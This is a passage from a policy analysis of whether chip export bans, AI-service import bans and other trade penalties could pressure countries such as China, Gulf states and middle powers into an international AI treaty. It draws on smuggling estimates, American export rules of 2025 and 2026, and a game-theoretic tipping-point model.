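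Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggling: 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing power, not counting rented chips. The researchers made one estimate from chips that went missing on the way to their buyers and another from sales on the Chinese grey market. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000 of the chips. The rest of the estimate depends largely on the share of smuggling that is detected, which the researchers put anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

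In the largest smuggling case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Trade records suggest much of the traffic goes through Malaysia. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though such records can also differ for innocent reasons.

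Paperwork can do little to stop restricted chips from being resold, as one traced shipment shows. In November 2026 the Taiwanese company Gigabyte confirmed that a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was one it had sold to a buyer in Malaysia. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte said it had the export permits and had signed agreements barring resale. Malaysia's government admitted that it had no specific law against re-exporting the chips.

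A country outside the treaty may still be able to smuggle in some chips, but these can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and Nvidia would not service large clusters of them. A country that wants a few thousand chips might get them all this way. China needs millions, and by Epoch AI's central estimate all the chips smuggled there amount to about 3 per cent of the world's stock.

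### Renting chips abroad

Export rules have mostly dealt with where chips go, but a Chinese company can use a chip without bringing it into China. An investor told the news agency AFP that a customer in Shenzhen can log in to Nvidia chips held legally in Johor, Malaysia (reported in Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*). Rented chips are the largest source in ChinaTalk's estimate and also the most uncertain, because cloud companies do not disclose their customers.

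ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That seems too cautious, since during training the chips exchange data mostly with one another inside the data centre, and much less has to cross a border. Rules on sending Chinese users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

Members could stop the renting of chips more easily than smuggling, since rented chips stay in buildings that inspectors can find. An American rule of November 2026 shows one way to do this. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world if they know that it gives a Chinese-owned company more computing power than roughly 760 H100s provide. The rule covers access through intermediaries, and can also apply to chips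 already in place if the data centre later takes on such a customer. By ChinaTalk's figures, China would lose over a third of its computing power if it could no longer rent any.

### Chinese chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI compares it with Nvidia:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
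| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillion operations a second | 2 | 13.5 |
| Approximate price of that chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power. Its best chip has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100.

Memory is now the tightest limit. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026, only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half of the total use slower memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign parts. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

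China's memory makers are expanding quickly. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. But by then Nvidia should get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from 2.7 times now. Without the best lithography machines, Huawei's manufacturer cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects this to last until at least 2030. Even on very optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be at most 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028.

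For some work, Huawei's chip is closer to Nvidia's than these figures suggest. The speed of running a model often depends on how fast a chip can read from memory, and by that measure Huawei's chip may offer as much per dollar as Nvidia's. Training a model on Huawei chips is harder. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried it with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips.

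A cut-off also helps the outsider's chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips also find faults in its software and help fix them. If China joined a treaty that restored its access to Nvidia, Huawei could lose customers, so it might lobby against joining, whereas American chemical companies lobbied for joining a treaty in 1997.

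### Do the controls hold China back?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. The British foreign-policy institute gives three reasons. Demand is so strong that smugglers will get around the controls. Developers can improve their models through better software, without more powerful chips. Countries benefit from AI by using it, and smaller models are often good enough for that. Chatham House would add limits on training, on the queries people can run, and on who can use powerful models through the cloud, because evading all of these at once is much harder.

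Good evidence supports the software argument. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that the cost of running a finished model as capable as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. However, the cost of training the most advanced models has not fallen in the same way.

Chatham House's main example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals. But DeepSeek may have relied on smuggling as well as ingenuity to get around the controls. In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that the company had developed a newer model with thousands of chips that smugglers took apart abroad and brought into China. DeepSeek did not comment, and Nvidia called such claims far-fetched.

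Better software also helps countries that still receive chips. Suppose that each year, improvements triple the useful work every chip can do. After two years, a country with a fixed stock of chips could do nine times as much, while members whose stock multiplies by 2.5 each year could do about 56 times as much. The ninefold gain may be enough for a government that wants AI to read hospital scans, but a government that wants to match its rivals' military systems would be far behind.

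Epoch AI makes the strongest case that the controls do limit China, based on production volume. It calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese suppliers can provide, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire also argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls.

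Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, and Epoch AI accepts that they do not stop Huawei's progress. So the two mostly disagree about how much computing power matters. China has shown that it can build strong models with far fewer chips. If a treaty required China to give up those models, losing more chips might not persuade it to join.

### Losing access to AI models

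If members also refuse to sell AI services, companies and public offices in a non-member country can no longer use the members' models over the internet. Many could switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own machines. The best of these trail the leading closed models by months. Gomes reports that by 2025 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, hosted over two million public models. Some of the smaller ones run on ordinary servers or even home computers.

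A country outside the treaty would therefore lose less than the price or popularity of the closed models suggests. The change might barely affect a translation service, but a delay of several months could be expensive for a bank that needs the best available protection against hackers.

This substitute is limited because running someone else's model does not give a country the ability to train its own, and the largest open-weight models still need many AI chips. The two bans therefore reinforce each other. If members withheld only their models, an outsider could buy chips and run downloaded models on them, and if they withheld only chips, it could pay to use their models. Under both bans, it would have to run downloaded models on whatever chips it could find.

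How well open-weight models could replace lost AI services also depends on who keeps publishing them. Some of the best-known come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. If China stayed out of a treaty, it could keep supplying other outsiders with new models. If it joined and the treaty stopped its companies from publishing, nobody could recall the copies already downloaded, but they would gradually become outdated, as old chips do.

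### Losing customers in member countries

If treaty members banned imports of AI services from a non-party, its AI companies would lose customers in those countries, and downloadable models would not replace those customers. The ban would matter only to countries that have AI services to sell. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Much of what the Chinese firms earn comes from users in China, whom a foreign ban would not affect. The threat of a ban may matter more to a company that hopes to expand abroad than its current earnings suggest.

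Some countries also export AI services by renting out chips, and a chip ban can destroy that industry. Malaysia has built many data centres for foreign customers. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that banks had halted about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres by mid-November, when American restrictions were still only possible. A country outside a treaty might likewise begin to lose investment as soon as the treaty's trade clause looked likely to take effect.

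### A small importer, a rich buyer and a chipmaking state

Most countries are small importers. Gomes cites a count in which only 39 countries had public cloud data centres and only 30 had AI chips for rent. A small country outside that group has few chips to lose and can use downloaded models for much of what it needs. It would mainly lose AI services, since its companies usually reach advanced models over the internet. It would also give up little by joining, so even a modest penalty could be enough to bring it in if membership does not require expensive inspections or new laws it cannot enforce.

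A rich buyer such as the United Arab Emirates has money and energy for large data centres but no chip industry of its own, so its plans depend on sellers' permission. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the American rule of November 2026 already requires a licence for advanced chips going there, except in deals that involve only approved companies. China could not easily replace the supply. A Gulf state that wanted chips with the power of 500,000 H100s in a year would need more than half of Huawei's output for 2026, which Chinese companies want for themselves. Smuggling that many chips into a few large, visible data centres would be hard to hide.

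Such a country probably has the most to lose relative to what a treaty would ask of it, unless it hopes to develop frontier models itself. It can also bargain, since members may want its investment, energy or cooperation on other matters, and it could hint that it will turn to China when Chinese chips improve.

A state with its own chip industry can survive a ban and may become less dependent on foreign suppliers over time, but it still loses a great deal. China would have to replace the foreign memory in its chips, its smuggled processors and its rented computing power all at once. A wider ban on advanced chips, like the one that Scher and colleagues' draft permits, would hurt more of its economy. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. But China would also give up far more than the other two by joining a strict treaty.

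## Whether states would enforce an AI cut-off, and whether holdouts would yield

A country outside an AI treaty will worry about losing chips and AI services only if it expects members to impose a cut-off and maintain it. Banning imports of outsiders' AI services can benefit a member's own AI companies, but banning chip exports reduces its chipmakers' sales, so its government must want the export ban for other reasons, mainly security.

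### Keeping out less regulated AI

Suppose a treaty requires safety tests, licences and inspections, and these raise the price of a member company's AI service from $100 to $110 a month. A rival in a non-party can still charge $100. Without an import ban, customers switch to the rival, the member's industry shrinks, and AI development moves to a country without the rules. The ozone treaty's import bans prevented this kind of leakage. AI companies in member states would lobby for such a ban, and their governments would have a reason to keep it as long as the rival's country stayed out.

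Businesses that use AI would lose from the ban, however, especially if the outsider's service was better as well as cheaper. If the outsider is the United States, many members have no comparable service, so the ban would protect hardly any domestic industry and would harm the banks and hospitals that use American models. The ban also would not stop anyone from downloading an outsider's open-weight model, because no sale takes place.

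Europe's experience with conditions on market access is mixed. Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft all adopted the European Union's 2016 privacy rules to keep their European customers, and Trager and colleagues credit those rules with influencing regulation in at least 120 countries. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, doubts that Europe could do the same with AI. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing its AI Act, and he expects any developer that finds the rules burdensome to enlist the American government's help. He thinks such laws work best while politicians are paying little attention, which is no longer true of AI. The EU was only asking companies to follow its rules, and refusing all AI services from a country is a much more hostile step.

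### AI that leaves no trace in a product

Members could probably detect most large purchases of foreign AI services, since the buyer has an account and pays bills. Goods made using AI are harder to identify because they may carry no trace of it, as with the circuit boards cleaned with CFCs.

Trager and colleagues cite the timber trade as a precedent for tracking products that look alike. The Forest Stewardship Council certifies sustainably harvested wood, and since nobody can tell a certified plank from an uncertified one, auditors follow the wood from forest to shop. A similar system for AI would require a manufacturer to record every model that it and its suppliers used. Digital marks can already show who owns a file and whether anyone has altered it. But AI use would be harder to track than wood, which passes through a few companies. Hundreds of engineers may contribute to a medical scanner,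 and any of them can ask a chatbot for advice without leaving a record.

Even a rule about a single use of AI needs detailed definitions. The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies exempts systems that only recommend products or content to users. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), a system loses the exemption if it can also generate text, images or software. The rule also counts chips in separate data centres together when they work as one. An AI treaty would need definitions like these for every service it restricted.

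The same rule provides for missing evidence. Exporters must obtain a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, and if the data centre refuses, officials presume that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. Treaty members could likewise presume that a non-party's goods were made with AI unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. As AI becomes an ordinary office tool, few manufacturers could prove that they had not used it, and the ban would spread to most of the non-party's industrial exports. Members would then lose much more trade than they had meant to risk.

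A milder method is used in shipping. Trager and colleagues describe how a ship can face costly inspections and delays if it deals with ports in a country that neglects international safety standards. Members could put a non-party's goods through similar slow checks. This penalty would be smaller than a cut-off, but members could impose it without proving that any particular item involved AI.

### What a chip ban costs the sellers

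Chips are easier to define and count, but refusing to sell them costs money. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not affect total revenue because so many other customers were waiting for chips.

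American AI companies may even gain from the ban. They have trouble building enough data centres at home, and Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* suggests that they could take over the capacity that Chinese companies have been renting abroad. A government has a stronger interest in keeping the ban if it expects its own companies to get the chips.

Once the chip shortage ends, security will be the main reason left to withhold chips. This motive makes the threat to withhold them believable, but it also makes it harder to believe that members will sell them to a country that joins. The ozone treaty did not have this problem, because members had no reason to refuse CFCs to a country that had joined. A government that withholds chips because it fears China's army may continue to do so after China signs an AI treaty, unless inspections remove the fear. China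 would then gain little by joining, however firmly members enforced the ban against outsiders.

### American chip policy in 2025 and 2026

The United States is the only country with a long record of withholding AI chips for security reasons, and its policy changed direction several times in two years.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which limited chip exports worldwide. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, destinations willing to accept certain security conditions were to receive the most advanced chips and models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That left Chinese companies free to rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and Mint cites a think tank's estimate that such rentals came to supply 24 per cent of China's AI computing power.

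In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was less powerful than Nvidia's best chips and is now two generations behind. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on such exports from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. One condition in the Federal Register is that a company may ship no more than half as many of these chips to China and Macau as it ships to US customers.

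The government also took a share of the sales, because the chips had to pass through the United States, where they incurred a 25 per cent tariff. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. A 25 per cent tariff on sales of that size would raise about $600 million. Such an arrangement gives the government a financial reason to make exceptions to its own ban.

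Officials do not seem to have vetted the buyers very strictly. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a *New York Times* investigation of one approved company, New Matrix, whose listed address was an empty building. The company's owners had ties to a private equity firm under American restrictions.

Few of the chips reached mainland China, though, because the Chinese government held them up. In July 2026 the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that exports of H200s had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The next month, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), Beijing was letting in limited numbers and requiring Chinese companies to keep most of their allowance outside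 the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without saying why.

Beijing wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. A government that turns away chips it is allowed to buy seems unlikely to change its AI policy to get them. Still, this was an older chip, Chinese companies could rent Nvidia's chips abroad, and Beijing may have hoped for better terms. Its refusal shows that China will give up some computing power to depend less on American suppliers, but not that it would accept losing all foreign chips and rentals at once.

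In November 2026 the United States tightened its policy again with a rule that restricts rentals of computing power, formally withdraws the diffusion rule, and requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Legal 500 reports that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status under American export controls. This resembles the stronger form of Trager and colleagues' plan, in which a country loses its own access if it does not enforce the restrictions on others.

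The restriction now covers chips but not model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Holland & Knight explains that withdrawing the diffusion rule also removed its controls on exporting weights.

It is unclear how long the new policy will last. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that, in the same month, Trump said the United States might sell China Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. He also helped Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of strict controls, return as Nvidia's chief executive after a brief absence.

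Congress, by contrast, has been trying to tighten export controls. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the House has passed a bill extending the controls to remote access. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for selling advanced chips to China. Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, would make companies verify where their chips are. If these bills become law, a president will find it harder to trade the controls away in negotiations.

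Chatham House calls American policy inconsistent and says this makes planning difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and other countries in the supply chain. Some controls on China have stayed in force since 2022 despite the lost sales, so outsiders have reason to believe that the United States will withhold chips. But the inconsistency is a problem for a treaty because outsiders can hope that a new president, a trade deal or lobbying by chipmakers will soon bring an exception. A treaty could make exceptions harder by requiring other members' consent, though a powerful supplier might still press for one, as the United States did for India in 2008.

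This record cannot show whether a country would accept limits on its AI in return for chips, because China could not escape the controls by accepting such limits. The diffusion rule came closest to offering such an exchange, but its conditions concerned security, and the government dropped it. Under the November rule, officials who review licences for the five countries consider how well each country enforces its own export controls. Malaysia could therefore improve its chances of approval by outlawing the resale of restricted chips. Under Belfield's proposed agreement, a country would instead qualify by regulating its AI developers and passing international checks.

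### Retaliation with minerals

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider chip controls. Manufacturers use these materials in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. According to Bloomberg's *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China accounts for 99 per cent of the world's primary production of low-purity gallium. During the 2025 trade war, China also restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets, and Bloomberg reports that its controls helped pressure Washington to back down.

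The two governments agreed to a truce in the autumn of 2025. China suspended the minerals ban for a year and paused further controls on rare earths. That November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) also suspended, for a year, a rule that extended its restrictions on certain foreign companies to their affiliates. So the United States has shown that it will hold back some technology controls when it depends on materials that China can cut off.

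A year later, China reacted differently, with its Commerce Ministry threatening countermeasures on 17 November 2026, the day after the United States announced the new restrictions on renting chips, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, China extended the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. The pause on rare-earth controls runs until 10 January.

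In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says China held back from new rare-earth controls because they would destroy the truce, and because Beijing sees Trump as its best hope of stopping further chip restrictions. Short extensions also allow China to threaten the same ban again a few weeks later.

Hagen and Schneider assume in their climate model that outsiders always retaliate, while Nordhaus assumes in his that they never do. China has sometimes retaliated and sometimes not, depending on what else it wanted. Its retaliation can also hurt more than the tariffs in those models. A tariff makes a member's exports less profitable, but a factory that runs out of gallium may have to stop making the chips that use it. Members of an AI treaty would need stockpiles or other sources of such materials before restricting trade with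 China, and new mines and refineries take years to build.

### When the holdouts are the suppliers

The largest consumers of CFCs joined the ozone treaty at the start. But the countries most likely to refuse a strict AI treaty are the United States and China, which lead in developing AI and supply much of what other countries need to use it.

Few companies can take the place of a missing AI chip supplier. According to Belfield, goods with both civilian and nuclear weapons uses each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A coalition may therefore have much less to withhold if one of the main suppliers stays out.

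Suppose the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan joined a treaty and the United States did not. The members could deny American companies new AI chips, since American chip designers depend on the members' machines, factories and memory. But the members would also lose American chip designs and the leading American models, and their chip factories would lose their largest customers. Such a ban could hurt both sides so badly that neither would expect the other to sustain it.

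Holland & Knight explain that the November rule requires chip factories anywhere in the world to have an American licence before they transfer certain advanced chips for designers that the United States has not approved. Taiwanese factories covered by the treaty could therefore also face conflicting rules from Washington and the treaty about whom they may supply.

### A gain larger than any trade loss

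A state may value what it expects from advanced AI more than all its trade with members. The tipping-point formula shows what happens then. When outsiders retaliate, joining pays once the number of other members exceeds:

k = (N − 1)/2 + (α − β) / [2(b − c)]

Here α − β is what a country gains by staying out, and b − c is what it loses on trade with each country in the other group. In the earlier example with ten countries, b − c was 0.5, so the last country outside lost 4.5 points of trade. It would join only if it gained less than that by staying out.

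Now suppose that one of the ten believes it has some chance of gaining a decisive military and economic advantage from AI if it stays out. It values that advantage at 100 points, and staying out still saves it the original 3 points as well. The table compares the earlier tariffs with a complete embargo, which would destroy all 5 points of trade with each partner:

| Chance of a decisive advantage | Gain from staying out | Tipping point with tariffs | Tipping point with a complete embargo |
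|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 4 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| 5% | 8 | None | 5.3 |
| 20% | 23 | None | 6.8 |
| 40% | 43 | None | 8.8 |
| 50% | 53 | None | None |

If the chance of gaining an advantage is 5 per cent, the formula shows that tariffs would make joining worthwhile only if there were at least 12.5 other members, and there are only nine other countries. A complete embargo takes 45 points from the last outsider, which is enough to make it join until the chance reaches 42 per cent. The numbers are invented, but whatever the real ones are, a government that thinks an advantage is valuable and likely enough will not join for the sake of trade.

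The formula also assumes that the gain from staying out is the same however many others join. With AI, that gain might grow as the treaty does. If each new member stops developing the most powerful models, the countries still outside have fewer rivals and a better chance of winning. In the tariff example, each new member makes joining 1 point more attractive to a country outside. If each new member also raises that country's gain from staying out by 2 points, joining becomes 1 point less attractive each time, and the tipping process reverses.

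Unlike a tariff, a chip ban makes the decisive advantage itself harder to reach. If losing chips cut the country's chance of reaching it from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, its gain from staying out would fall from 23 points to 4, and even the tariffs would have a tipping point again. A ban is more likely to work against a rich country without a chip industry than against China.

A government's decision also depends on how dangerous it believes AI to be. If it thinks winning the race is as likely to lead to a catastrophic loss of 100 points as to an advantage worth 100, the two cancel out. Its gain from staying out of the treaty then falls back to 3 points, and modest trade penalties could persuade it to join. For a state close to building the most powerful AI, evidence that the technology is dangerous may therefore be a stronger reason to join than a larger embargo.

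### Leicht's case against middle-power coalitions

Some middle powers hold important positions in the chip supply chain, so a coalition of them might still try to pressure the United States and China. The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI propose this in a paper. Leicht considers the paper honest about what it would take to change American policy, but he thinks the plan is impossible to sell. His reasons are that countries would have no easy way to back down once they had started, any member could gain a great deal by defecting, and the members would have very different governments and interests.

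The United States already has ways to reward a defector. Under the November rule, its officials decide case by case whether chips may go to Malaysia, Singapore or Brazil, and they can make exceptions for approved companies in the United Arab Emirates. Washington could offer chips to the first country that left the coalition and tighten controls on the rest. Each remaining member would then carry more of the burden of confronting a superpower and have more reason to leave.

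Leicht also argues that the plan asks governments to use their limited influence on a global goal when they need it for their own defence and economies. Even promoting the plan could do harm, in his view, because Americans would resent an attempt to regulate their companies from abroad and might turn against other international agreements on AI. He would prefer that middle powers protect themselves from misuse of AI and strengthen their economies, which might eventually give them more influence over how others develop AI.

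The coalition proposal addresses some of these objections. Its membership threshold lets governments sign before they risk any trade, and its joint penalties are meant to spread retaliation. According to the proposal, middle powers would not be sacrificing their own interests, because without a coalition they would have to ally with a superpower and hope that it still respected their independence after winning the AI race, and they would have no say over a technology that might kill their citizens.

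These answers are more convincing for the period before the restrictions start than after. A government that has only signed loses little by waiting for others, but once penalties and retaliation begin, it has no easy way out. Even if retaliation is spread across the coalition, the United States could still offer one member better terms. Whether the plan serves a country's interests depends mostly on how likely its government thinks disaster or domination is, and few governments have acted as though they think either is likely.

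Leicht accepts that countries with important positions in the chip supply chain have real leverage. He calls using it "economically suicidal", but thinks they might use it anyway if AI damaged their economies or security badly enough.
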